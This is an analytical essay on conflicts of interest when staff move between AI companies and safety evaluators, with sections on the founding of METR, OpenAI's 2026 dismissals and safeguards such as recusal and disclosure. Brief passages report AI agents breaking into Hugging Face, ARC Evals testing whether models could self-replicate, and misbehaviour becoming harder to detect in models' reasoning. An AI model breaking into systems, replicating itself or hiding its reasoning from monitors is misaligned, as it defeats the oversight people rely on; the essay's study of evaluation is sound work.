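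In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked experts how AI companies might influence US policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. In 15 of the interviews, experts mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, for instance by deciding which risks policymakers discuss. Experts mentioned lobbying and other direct advocacy in 13 interviews, and influence over academics in 10.

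Some of the experts did not think the revolving door was a major problem yet, while others expected it to become one once governments had rules to enforce. One compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, because there were few credible experts who neither worked for the industry nor wanted to.

Two of the experts brought up Cédric O, a former senior French official who had been critical of technology companies. After co-founding the AI company Mistral, he lobbied for an exemption from European AI rules that would have benefited the company. His new job may have changed his mind, or he may have sincerely believed that those particular rules would harm a small European company. The case is striking because his position shifted in his new company's favor, but people may also remember it better for that reason than cases in which someone changed jobs and kept their opinions.

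Another expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues argued that a company doesn't have to pay anyone to change their mind if it can back researchers who already agree with it. This applies directly to safety non-profits. Each researcher would be independent, but those who agreed with the companies would have more money, better jobs and a larger audience. Policymakers could get a distorted picture even though everyone said what they sincerely believed.

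The interviews show what well-placed experts believed in early 2024, before the United States was enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues found some of the experts through people they knew, and did not approach anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose AI models. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

A later study, *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), listed 27 ways in which companies influence policy and looked for them in 100 news articles about the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. It found 249 examples. The most common involved claims that regulation stifles innovation, and companies breaking laws or stretching their meaning, but some involved the revolving door.

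News articles are a poor guide to how common the revolving door is, because they may miss an official who quietly softens a proposal before applying for a job. A company's public complaint about red tape is easier to report. The 249 examples are therefore more useful for showing the variety of methods than for ranking them.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,664 public comments on 40 American government proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and more legal sources. This counts against the idea that companies were swamping officials with technical material.

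This is mildly reassuring, but companies have other ways to reach officials, including private meetings. Tran and colleagues also counted sources without judging whether they were sound or whether a comment changed the final rule. A civil society group could cite many papers in its comment and still depend on an AI company for funding.

### What carries over to safety non-profits

If safety evaluators behave like these other professionals, any bias will probably be a modest leniency towards a company where they hope to work, on questions that have no clear right answer. They will probably not be lenient towards the AI industry in general.

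In most professions, bias towards a future employer would affect few decisions. The patent examiners who later joined law firms handled only 7% of applications, and most of those came from firms that did not go on to hire them. In AI safety, however, a handful of companies develop the most capable models, and a leading evaluator may test models from several of them, so an evaluator who leaves for one of these companies has quite likely judged its models already.

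AI evaluators may also be more tempted than patent examiners to favour a future employer. In 2024 a patent examiner with two years' experience earned between $75,000 and $104,000, and a new patent attorney could earn up to $160,000. Examiners showed favouritism when they had that much to gain. An evaluator who moves to a leading AI company may be able to earn several times their non-profit salary, including shares.

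However, a safety non-profit has less to offer in return. It can't grant a patent, impose a fine or stop a company from selling its product. A lenient report might spare the company some embarrassment, but the company could usually release the model anyway. The company therefore has little reason to reward leniency with a job, and good reason to hire people who can find flaws before its customers do. This makes the human capital hypothesis more plausible for evaluators than for patent examiners.

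A patent examiner can read a law firm's application without the firm's permission, and the SEC can demand documents, but organisations that evaluate AI models depend on the companies for early access. Everyone on their staff therefore has a reason to avoid offending those companies, including people who would never work for one.

Comparing people who left with people who stayed would not detect this kind of pressure, because it affects both groups. An evaluator's staff, like the Moody's analysts Kempf studied, could look equally strict and still all be too lenient. It would be better to compare the staff with researchers who tested the same model after its release, when they no longer needed the company's permission.

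Many people work at safety non-profits because they think AI could cause a catastrophe, and some have turned down much better paid jobs to do so. They may be harder to tempt than an analyst who mainly wants a successful career. But they often have firm opinions about which companies act responsibly, and those opinions affect both what they write and where they want to work. Part of Joe Carlsmith's case for joining Anthropic, for example, was that he thought it probably did more good than harm.

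Favouritism is harder to identify in AI than at the patent office. Tabakovic and Wollmann could argue that established patent law firms are much alike, so examiners had little reason to admire one far more than another. But AI safety researchers disagree strongly about the merits of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. If an evaluator praises a company's safeguards and takes a job there a year later, they may have praised the safeguards to get the job, or taken the job because they admired the safeguards.

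Some errors in AI testing are also easier to spot than others. If an evaluator reports that a model refuses to help with cyberattacks, outsiders can check this within hours of the model's release. If the evaluator concludes that the risk of losing control of the model is acceptably low, nobody may be able to prove them wrong for years. Any bias is more likely to affect the second kind of conclusion, which also matters more to a company deciding whether to release the model.

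AI safety is probably too small a field for a study like the one on patents. Suppose evaluators normally reached a favourable verdict 63% of the time, the same as the overall grant rate in the patent data, and this rose to 72% for their future employers. Researchers would need about 420 verdicts on future employers and 420 on other companies to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. The field has one or two thousand people, most of whom never test a model for an outside evaluator, so collecting that many verdicts could take many years.

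An experiment would be quicker because evaluators would not have to change jobs first. Researchers could give them identical test results, attribute the results to different companies and ask how dangerous each model seemed. If former OpenAI employees consistently rated models as less dangerous when the results were attributed to OpenAI, or people hoping to join Anthropic did the same for Anthropic, that would be direct evidence of bias. The experiment would also reveal grudges against a former employer.

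## What knowledge moves with a leader and what each organisation loses

Under the human capital hypothesis, people take valuable expertise with them when they change jobs. A safety non-profit that recruits a leader from an AI company usually relies on this, because much of what it wants to know about the company is unpublished. The company then has to work without that leader.

### Tacit knowledge

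Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, and they pass it on mainly by working together. An engineer may sense early in a training run that something has gone wrong without being able to list the signs. A new colleague could read everything the engineer has written and still miss the problem, but might learn to spot it after working with the engineer for a few months.

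*Technological Catching-Up of Korea and Taiwan In the Global Semiconductor Industry* (Song, 2000) explains why firms hire people to get knowledge of this kind. The most advanced know-how in an industry is often tacit, and the firms that have it seldom want to share it. Even a willing firm might have to send some of its best people to teach it. A firm that has fallen behind can instead hire an engineer from a leading one, who can solve new problems as well as pass on solutions to old ones. But the firm needs some expertise of its own to use what the engineer knows.

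Safety non-profits have a similar problem. A company's safety report describes the tests that staff ran, but it may not mention the tests they considered and dropped, or how close they came to delaying the model. Someone who took part in those decisions knows this and can judge which parts of the next report deserve suspicion.

### What a leader can bring

A former AI company leader can help a non-profit in at least three ways:

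- **How decisions are made.** The leader knows roughly who approves a training run or a release, what evidence they ask for, and how late a bad result can still cause a delay. An evaluator can then deliver its findings while they still matter.
- **Which tests are feasible.** An outsider might ask for a month of access to a finished model when the company plans to release it in two weeks. A former insider is more likely to ask for something the company can provide, and to notice when it refuses something easy.
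- **Whom to call.** A message to the engineer who ran a test may get an answer in an hour, while a letter to the press office may get none.

The leader is not allowed to bring trade secrets, which are valuable because competitors don't know them, or other material covered by a confidentiality agreement. All American states have laws against revealing a former employer's trade secrets, according to Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009).

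A leader's experience is often hard to separate from confidential information. The economist Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1962 that legal protection could be only a partial barrier because an item of information is so difficult to define (quoted in Singh and Agrawal, *Recruiting for Ideas*, 2010). For example, if a leader avoids proposing a safety test because their old company spent months on it without success, a court would struggle to say what the leader had taken.

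Lawsuits can still be a serious threat. In July 2026 Apple was suing OpenAI and two of its employees for allegedly stealing trade secrets, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*. OpenAI, which replied that it had no interest in other companies' secrets, can afford to defend itself. But a $500,000 lawsuit could seriously deplete a start-up's resources, as Marx and Fleming point out in *Non-compete Agreements*, and a small charity would be just as vulnerable.

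Some employers also use non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to work for a competitor for a fixed time after they leave, typically one or two years. California treats most of these agreements as void, but most other states enforce them if the terms are reasonable. A safety non-profit doesn't usually compete with AI companies, so non-competes matter more to people who later want to return to industry, or who join an evaluator that has started selling products, as Apollo Research has.

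Marx and Fleming explain that employers like non-competes because it is much easier to find out where a former employee works than what they have told their new colleagues. An AI company in California can't rely on non-competes, so it has more reason to enforce its confidentiality rules strictly.

### Evidence from inventors who changed jobs

Researchers have used patents to measure how much knowledge moves with people. A patent lists related earlier inventions, so its citations suggest where its ideas came from. They are an imperfect guide because patent examiners add many of them.

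In 1999 Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut used patents to study the semiconductor industry. According to Song, they found that knowledge stayed local only in regions where engineers often moved between nearby firms and seldom left the area. This suggests that being close together isn't enough to spread ideas between firms. But regions differ in many ways, so the comparison can't prove that the engineers' moves were responsible.

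Song's own study followed individual engineers who had patented in the United States and later in Korea or Taiwan. He found 78 probable matches and kept the 28 he was confident about. They had filed 72 patents before moving and 82 afterwards. He compared the patents they cited after moving with similar patents they had not cited, and found that the engineers had built on the work of their old American employers.

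Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, asked when a hiring firm gains most from such a move, again using the patents of engineers who left American firms for foreign ones. Knowledge was more likely to move with the engineer when the new firm was less tied to its own past research, when the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew, and when the engineer worked outside the firm's main technical areas.

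A young safety non-profit that hires its first leader from an AI company meets the first condition and probably the second. It doesn't meet the third, because it will almost certainly put the leader in charge of its main work. An evaluator that already employs many former company staff would probably learn less from hiring another.

Singh and Agrawal thought studies like these exaggerated the effect of hiring. A firm may recruit an inventor because it already plans to work in the inventor's field, in which case it would have cited their patents more often anyway. They found that hiring firms cited recruits' patents unusually often even before the recruits arrived. To allow for this, they measured how much the citation rate changed after the move and compared it with the change for similar patents by other inventors.

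On average, hiring an inventor still increased a firm's use of that inventor's earlier ideas by about 202%. The firm's citations of each earlier patent rose from 0.0140 to 0.0396 a year. However, Singh and Agrawal's method can't rule out that some firms changed direction at the same time as they hired.

Singh and Agrawal found that almost half of the increase in a firm's use of a recruit's earlier ideas came from the recruit building on their own work. Colleagues who had not collaborated with the recruit accounted for only a third. Singh and Agrawal had expected the recruit's share to shrink as colleagues learned, but it hardly did. A non-profit that hires a former AI company leader may therefore gain one very knowledgeable person without its other staff learning much, and it could lose most of the benefit if that person leaves.

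These studies are all about inventors moving between organisations that patent their work, and a leader's knowledge of how a company makes decisions never appears in a patent. The studies make it very likely that people take their expertise with them, but the percentages shouldn't be applied to AI safety.

### Michigan's accidental experiment

Michigan banned non-compete agreements in 1905. In March 1985 its legislature repealed the ban, apparently by accident, while reforming its competition laws. Lawyers soon noticed and told their clients. Because few people had expected the change, it gave researchers a rare chance to study the effects of non-competes.

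*Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008) traced the careers of 98,468 inventors who had patented before the repeal, in Michigan or in one of ten states where non-competes remained unenforceable, and found 27,478 changes of employer. Job moves were becoming more common elsewhere, so the study looked at whether mobility in Michigan had fallen relative to the other states.

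Inventors in Michigan changed employers less often after the state began allowing non-compete agreements, though estimates of the fall vary. Marx and Fleming later put it at 8.1% relative to other states, while the 2008 draft had estimated 19.8% for inventors outside the car industry. Both found that the change affected specialists most. In the later account, Michigan inventors with highly specialised skills were twice as likely to stay with their employers. People who have trained one of the world's most capable AI models are among the most specialised workers, so California's refusal to enforce non-competes probably matters more to them than to the average engineer.

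Reinmuth and Rockall (2023), in *Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, found that non-competes also reduced innovation, probably because less knowledge passed between firms. This is a good argument for leaving people free to move, but a weaker one in AI safety, where some people would prefer knowledge of how to build more capable models to spread slowly. A confidentiality agreement can protect that knowledge while letting the person who has it work for a charity.

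Non-competes also affected people who were never sued. Marx interviewed 52 patent holders in speech recognition and found that a quarter of those who had signed a non-compete and then changed jobs had left the field. None of those who left had been sued, but they had acted on a guess about what their employer might do.

### From OpenAI to METR

METR is the clearest example of expertise moving from an AI company into a safety non-profit. Its founder, Beth Barnes, was an alignment researcher at OpenAI until 2022, according to PrivacyTools' *METR*. By then, Paul Christiano had also left OpenAI and was running the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small organisation working on theory.

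ARC hired Barnes in 2022 and started ARC Evals, a project that explored how outsiders could evaluate the most advanced models. According to PulseAugur's *ARC Evals is now METR*, Christiano stayed focused on his own research but advised the project, as did Holden Karnofsky. ARC Evals described itself on an early web page as a small team, largely separate from the rest of ARC, that was working with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models.

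The team wanted to know whether a model could survive without human help by earning money, renting servers and making copies of itself. Staff gave the model a task and repeatedly asked it for its next action. If the action was safe and legal, they carried it out and told the model the result. If the model tried to send an email, a researcher received the message and replied. When the model got stuck, the team adjusted its instructions slightly to see whether it could get further.

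In ARC Evals' tests, even the best public models failed at fairly basic steps. But ARC Evals warned that the tests might underestimate what the models could do, because it had not yet fine-tuned them (trained them further to correct particular weaknesses). People who have trained models themselves are more likely to think of this problem.

Personal connections may also have helped the project get access. Its two partners were OpenAI, where Barnes and Christiano had worked, and Anthropic, which some of Christiano's former colleagues had founded. It is unclear how much these connections mattered, since both companies had their own reasons to want outside testing. Experience at OpenAI did not give the team a ready-made method. ARC Evals said it was still learning how best to work with AI companies and had not completed an evaluation it considered authoritative.

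On 19 September 2023 ARC Evals announced it would become independent, and on 4 December it renamed itself METR. ARC lost its evaluation work but could continue its theoretical research, because the two had been largely separate. METR kept the team together, which matters when much of what people know depends on the colleagues they work with. Christiano was a METR board member and technical adviser but is no longer affiliated, according to METR's biography of him.

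METR later tested several OpenAI and Anthropic models before their release, including OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and o3. Barnes's experience at OpenAI probably helped most at the beginning. By 2026 that experience was four years old, and METR had learned far more from its own evaluations than any one person could have brought from a company.

### How quickly inside knowledge ages

In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter, PYMNTS reported. If a company released a new leading model every three months, someone who had left 15 months earlier, as Miles Brundage had when he launched AVERI, would have missed five releases.

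A leader's knowledge goes out of date at different rates. Knowledge of a particular model's weaknesses may stop being useful when its successor arrives. Knowing who makes decisions is useful until the next reorganisation. Someone who left OpenAI early in 2024 might have known to call Lilian Weng, its head of safety systems, but Weng left that year, and her successor, Johannes Heidecke, left in 2026. Knowing how launch deadlines affect safety testing should be useful for years, because every leading company has deadlines.

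Consulting for the company could keep a former leader up to date, but only on what the company chose to show them. It could also make their public work harder. If a current consultant correctly guesses something about the company's next model, they will look as if they have leaked a secret, whereas someone who left two years ago can speculate freely and will seem perceptive if they are right. To be safe, consultants might have to avoid the subjects on which their knowledge is most current.

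If the company gave the non-profit itself access, several staff could learn from it, and the knowledge would not depend on one person's private contract. Non-profits can also hire people who left more recently, or ask a company to appoint an employee who can answer their questions. OpenAI made this last kind of arrangement with METR in 2026, and it ended badly for the employee.

### The dismissals of October 2026

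After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the company brought in METR to investigate. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical contact. METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later named as Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

OpenAI said three safety researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI did not say what the information was or who had received it.

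The researchers replied in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that they had kept to the company's mission and "the working norms of the time", and denied being the source of a press leak. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak separately said he had been told he was fired for how he communicated with METR. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had given him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the letter he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

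OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said its investigation had found violations of clear policies, and it called the violations a breach of trust.

Both sides could be sincere. OpenAI may have had a written rule about sharing information, and the researchers may have broken it while doing what their colleagues had done for months. If so, the dispute is about whether the company should have warned them before enforcing the rule so harshly. It would be a different matter if they had sent METR secrets it didn't need for its investigation, or if OpenAI had used a minor breach to get rid of people who were causing it trouble. The messages and the rules at the time would probably settle this, but OpenAI has published neither.

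METR should know what Korbak sent it, so its account would help. But METR relies on OpenAI for access and may have promised to keep the details confidential. The researchers addressed their letter to several oversight groups, including the Safety and Security Committee, which Christiano had just joined. He understands this kind of work better than most directors would, but he is a former METR board member, so he isn't a neutral judge of a dispute about METR.

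A company is entitled to stop its staff from sharing secrets, even with an organisation it has invited in. METR might see something that would help a competitor or a hacker. But OpenAI's remaining staff don't know exactly what Korbak did wrong, so their safest course is to tell outside evaluators as little as possible. Like Marx's speech recognition engineers, they may avoid things that nobody has forbidden. OpenAI could prevent this by publishing a short list of what an appointed contact may share and naming who can approve anything else.

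OpenAI also lost a good deal of expertise through the dismissals. Korbak had previously worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research. OpenAI had therefore gained from the same movement between organisations that safety non-profits rely on. All three can use their general experience in another job, but what they learned about the Hugging Face attack probably remains confidential unless METR has published it.

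### The end of the AGI Readiness team

Singh and Agrawal quote the economist Herbert Simon, who warned that how long an organisation keeps what it has learned depends on "what people leave behind them when they depart". A departing leader can leave documents, trained colleagues and a successor. OpenAI has lost several safety leaders, and outsiders can see some of what they left behind.

When Brundage resigned in October 2024 to work more independently, OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team, which had advised the company on how prepared it and the world were for more capable AI. Quartz reported that the team's economic researchers moved to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and its other members joined other teams. OpenAI therefore kept most of the team's members and at least one part of its work.

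The company no longer had a team whose main job was to ask whether it was ready. The former members could still raise the question, but they now had other managers and priorities. An economist studying AI's effect on jobs, for example, has no particular reason to tell executives that their security is too weak for the next model.

Breaking up an advisory team can be reasonable, because its members may have more influence working alongside the people who build models than sending memos from a separate department. To find out whether this happened at OpenAI, someone would need to know whether its leaders still asked for advice on readiness, who gave it and whether the leaders acted on it. It is also unclear whether OpenAI closed the team because Brundage was leaving or was already considering it.

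### Johannes Heidecke's departure

Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 and became head of safety systems in 2024. His work included aligning models and testing them for dangerous capabilities (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). News emerged on 10 July 2026 of his departure and of a reorganisation that put OpenAI's safety and research teams under one leader.

This handover was more orderly than the one in 2024. Saachi Jain, who had already led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems while the company looked for a permanent replacement. Jain reported to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. The teams kept working and had a leader who knew them, so OpenAI probably lost less tacit knowledge than if it had appointed an outsider.

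The safety teams became less separate from research. Chen argued that faster training had made safety work harder to coordinate, and that the change would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. This could well be true, since a safety team that first sees a model a week before launch has little time to change it. But Glaese was now responsible for both research progress and safety, and when the two conflicted, she might settle the matter without anyone more senior hearing about it. Stan noted that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

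OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack the same month. The leadership change may have distracted the people who should have been watching the agents, but the reported warning signs in June came before the reorganisation became public. An investigator would need to know who received the warning and whether that person still held the same job in July.

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had resigned by early October. He wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", an approach he considered too dangerous for more capable AI. He thought AI companies should learn from nuclear power stations, which use layers of backup so that one mistake can't cause a disaster (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). If he is right, a safety non-profit might sometimes learn more by hiring a nuclear engineer than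 by hiring another former AI executive.

Losing several people from one small specialism is worse than losing the same number from across a company. Korbak and Balesni both worked on whether people can detect a model's misbehaviour by reading its written reasoning. Korbak had been investigating why misbehaviour had become harder to detect this way in OpenAI's Astra models. If only one of them had left, the other could have explained the unfinished work to a replacement. OpenAI may have other experts who can continue the work, but the company hasn't said who took over.

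### Handing over a non-profit

A safety non-profit may find it harder to replace a leader than OpenAI does. AVERI is small, and companies and donors talk to it partly because of its founder's reputation. Conjecture, a small company, closed after its chief executive decided to move on, though it was already short of money.

A non-profit can reduce the risk of losing knowledge when its leader leaves by having a second person attend meetings with AI companies, so that the leader isn't its only contact. It can also put access agreements in the organisation's name and record why it chose or rejected particular tests. ARC Evals had about two and a half months between announcing its independence and becoming METR, and a new chief executive would also benefit from a few months of overlap with their predecessor.

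A leader who came from an AI company may let private information influence their decisions but never be able to share it with a successor. The successor may then drop a project without knowing why the leader thought it important. Non-profits should try to base major decisions on reasons that the leader can share with at least a few colleagues.

An organisation that loses someone can also learn from them later. *Should auld acquaintance be forgot* (Corredoira and Rosenkopf, 2010), a study of the semiconductor industry, found that knowledge flowed back to firms from the places their former employees had gone. OpenAI could similarly benefit from METR's research or Brundage's work on audits, particularly if old colleagues still talk to each other. It publicly wished Brundage well when he left, but its former employees at METR may be more careful about what they say to its staff now that an OpenAI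 employee has lost his job over such conversations.

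## Disclosure, recusal, divestment and waiting periods

A safety non-profit that hires someone from an AI company can publish the person's remaining ties (disclosure), keep them out of decisions about the company (recusal), ask them to sell their shares (divestment), or make them wait before starting certain work (a cooling-off period). Medicine, accounting and government have used these safeguards for decades, so there is some evidence on how well they work.

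### Telling people about a tie

Disclosure is the least demanding safeguard, because nobody has to give up a job or any money. It relies on readers trusting a conflicted adviser less, and on the adviser not becoming more biased in response.

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested both assumptions in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students at Carnegie Mellon University looked briefly at jars of coins from a distance and guessed how much money each held. Other students, who had examined the jars up close, advised them. The guessers earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, but others earned more when it was too high, and only some of the guessers knew this.

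| What the adviser gained from | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16 | $14 |
| A high guess, without the guesser knowing | $20 | $17 |
| A high guess, with the guesser knowing | $24 | $18 |

Guessers who knew about the conflict took about $6 off the advice, compared with $3 for those who did not. But their advisers had raised the advice by $4, more than the extra discount of roughly $3, so the guessers earned less than if nobody had told them. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, and felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned.

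The experiment is good evidence that disclosure can backfire, but the guessers had no second adviser, and the advisers had no reputation to protect and could not refuse the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers refuse the conflict, and many did when they would have had to disclose it. Sah later found, in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (2019), that disclosure could make advice less biased when it reminded advisers that their clients came first.

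Disclosure should therefore work best for ties that a leader can still avoid. A leader may refuse a company's consultancy if the contract will appear on the non-profit's website. But one who already owns shares they can't sell has no such choice, and is closer to the advisers in the coin experiment. Even then, outsiders need to know about the shares to ask for a second opinion.

### What American charities must report

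The law requires much less disclosure than readers of evaluators' reports would want. Most sizeable American charities file a public tax return, Form 990, every year. It lists all directors and officers, whatever they earn, and the best-paid employees, but omits any pay they get from an unrelated AI company.

Schedule L of the form covers a charity's dealings with "interested persons", such as directors, their relatives and companies they control. The charity must report loans to them, grants that benefit them and larger business deals with them. It must also report paying a director's sister more than $10,000 a year as an employee. But a company counts as controlled only if insiders and their families own more than 35% of it, and hardly any former employee of a large AI company owns that much. The imaginary non-profit employee with 20,000 Anthropic shares could therefore become a director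 without the shares appearing on the form.

A charity also reports on the form whether it has a written conflict of interest policy and whether its leaders must declare their interests every year. It can answer no, because federal tax law doesn't require a policy. The charity must give the tax authorities the names of its large donors but can remove those names from the public copy of the form.

The information also arrives late. A charity whose financial year ends in December 2026 must file its tax return by mid-May 2027 and can get an extension to mid-November. The public might wait 22 months to learn about a deal made in January 2026. Journalists can use the return to investigate a charity's past, but it is not much help to someone deciding whether to trust a safety report published this week.

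### Stepping out of a decision

Recusal works well when a conflict affects only a few decisions. Suppose a non-profit's board makes 40 decisions a year, and one member owns shares in an AI company. If two of the decisions concern that company, the member can leave the room for those two and still do 95% of the job. If 30 of them do, the member has to sit out

30 ÷ 40 = 75%

of the work. The board would then be better off with a different member, or with the same member after they had sold the shares.

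This is why recusal from matters involving OpenAI is practical for Christiano as a government adviser, but a similar promise from a director of the OpenAI Foundation would be useless. Recusal also works badly for a chief executive. If an evaluator's chief executive steps aside from a report on their old company, a deputy who depends on them for promotion has to approve it. It would be safer for the deputy to answer to the board on that project.

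The best evidence on recusal comes from the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on new medicines. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns* (Peter Lurie and colleagues, 2006) examined 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At least one member or consultant disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but the committees recused only about 1% of members. Excluding the conflicted members' votes would have made most results less favourable to the drug, but would not have changed which side won.

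That is reassuring about the votes, but it can't show whether conflicted members persuaded their colleagues during the discussion. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Genevieve Pham-Kanter, 2014), a later study of the same committees, found that members whose only tie was to the company seeking approval tended to favour its drug, while those who also had ties to its competitors did not. If AI evaluators are similar, someone who has consulted for only one AI company is a greater risk than someone who has advised several.

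American heart associations allow partial recusal on the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A member with a relevant tie can discuss the recommendations it affects but can't vote on them (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*). This arrangement suits a former AI company leader chosen for their knowledge, but if they are persuasive, losing one vote won't reduce their influence much.

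### Selling or giving away shares

A leader who has sold their shares no longer gains when the company does well, but they may owe a lot of tax. If the shares cost them almost nothing and the tax rate were 30%, selling $1 million worth would leave them with about $700,000. US government officials can often postpone this tax if ethics rules make them sell, but charity employees can't.

Giving the shares to a charity usually avoids the tax, but the leader gives up all the money. Who receives the shares also matters. Bak-Coleman imagines a founder who gives his shares to his sister and then sets up an organisation to evaluate the company. He no longer owns the shares, but a bad report would still cost his family money.

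Some leaders cannot sell their shares when they want to. METR's founder, Barnes, wrote that she could sell her OpenAI shares only at intervals and would otherwise have sold them sooner. OpenAI did not let her donate them, put them in a fund for later charitable gifts, or give them to another employee. In September 2021, while still at OpenAI, she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of any equity she had in the company.

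A pledge to give 80% of one's shares to charity greatly reduces the financial conflict but doesn't end it. If someone with $1 million of shares made this pledge and the price fell by 10%, they would personally lose $20,000 instead of $100,000. Their chosen charities would lose the other $80,000, which most people would also care about. But a pledge can take effect immediately, whereas a sale may have to wait for the company's permission. Until the sale, the non-profit can also keep the person away from reports on that company.

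Selling shares may not undo their effect on the owner's opinions. In *Persistent Bias in Advice-Giving* (2016), Zhuoqiong Chen and Tobias Gesche offered some advisers a bonus for recommending the riskiest of three investments. Half of them recommended it, compared with 4% of advisers without a bonus. When the advisers later recommended one of the same investments with no bonus on offer, those who had been offered the bonus earlier were still almost six times as likely as the others to choose the riskiest.

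The advisers may have wanted to be consistent with their first answer, so the effect could be weaker for a leader who sells before writing anything about the company. Still, a leader should sell before the first evaluation if possible. Someone who has spent two years defending a company's safety record while owning its shares may go on defending it after selling them.

### Making people wait

A cooling-off period sets a minimum time between two jobs, or between a job and a particular kind of work. American auditors have had one since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. If a company hires a member of its outside audit team into a senior financial reporting job too soon after they worked on its audit, the accounting firm can no longer audit the company.

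The required gap is at least one year, counted back from the start of the audit under way when the person is hired, so the wait can last well over 12 months. People may still change jobs sooner, but the accounting firm then risks losing the client, which gives both the firm and the company a reason to delay the move.

Research on the problem this rule addresses is mixed. *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004) found signs of more aggressive accounting at companies with former partners of their audit firm as officers or directors. *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Quality* (Geiger et al., 2005) found little evidence that executives hired from the company's auditor manipulated earnings more than other recruits did.

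Copying the accountants' rule directly could backfire in AI safety. If an evaluator had to stop testing a company's models whenever the company hired one of the evaluator's staff, the company could get rid of a strict evaluator by offering somebody there a job. Few organisations could take over the testing. It would be better to bar the departing employee from dealing with their old colleagues for a year and have someone else review their last reports on the company.

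Accountants also have a rule for moves in the opposite direction. Someone who joins an audit firm from a client can't help audit that client's accounts for any period in which they worked there. The same rule would work well for safety non-profits. A researcher from OpenAI could join an evaluator and start testing other companies' models immediately, but couldn't test models that OpenAI developed while they worked there.

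How much work a newcomer could still do after recusal depends on how many companies the evaluator tests. If it divided its time equally among five, the newcomer could do four-fifths of the work. If it tested only OpenAI and Anthropic, they could do half. A complete ban on working for a year would be much harder on a non-profit, which could seldom afford to pay someone not to work. METR's founder explained in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a series of online posts, that METR has to compete directly with AI companies for staff who understand the latest safety research.

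Waiting periods can also discourage people from taking a job. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Raymond Fisman and colleagues, 2025) examines American states that stopped former legislators from lobbying for a time after they left office. After these laws took effect, fewer new candidates ran for office and serving legislators were less likely to leave. The drop in new candidates was especially large among moderates and independents. A safety non-profit that restricted its staff's future jobs might similarly lose applicants who weren't already committed to a career in the field.

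The effect on conduct is harder to measure. US federal employees face a one-year limit on contacting their old agency only if their base salary is above a certain level. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2022) found unusually many salaries just below that level. The pattern was concentrated in agencies that had broad powers and dealt with high-paying industries, where about a third of regulators appeared to give up 5% of their potential pay to avoid the limit. These regulators also issued fewer and less costly rules than their colleagues.

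The study does not prove that people who value an industry job were lenient in order to get one, since they may simply prefer lighter regulation. It does show that some people will give something up to avoid a cooling-off period. If a non-profit applied one only to staff above a certain rank, people might turn down promotion. A rule based on what someone had evaluated would be harder to avoid.

### What the evaluators' rules cover

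AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations, is the closest thing outside evaluators have to a common standard. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations. The standard requires evaluators to publish a conflict of interest policy and disclose potential conflicts relevant to each evaluation. It also bars the company being tested from controlling the evaluator. Bak-Coleman found several gaps in AEF-1, although at about 19 pages it is much longer than the one-page policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors.

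The largest gap concerns timing. AEF-1's checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company or its direct competitors. It has no specific question about a job that ended last month, an earlier consultancy or a pending job offer. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

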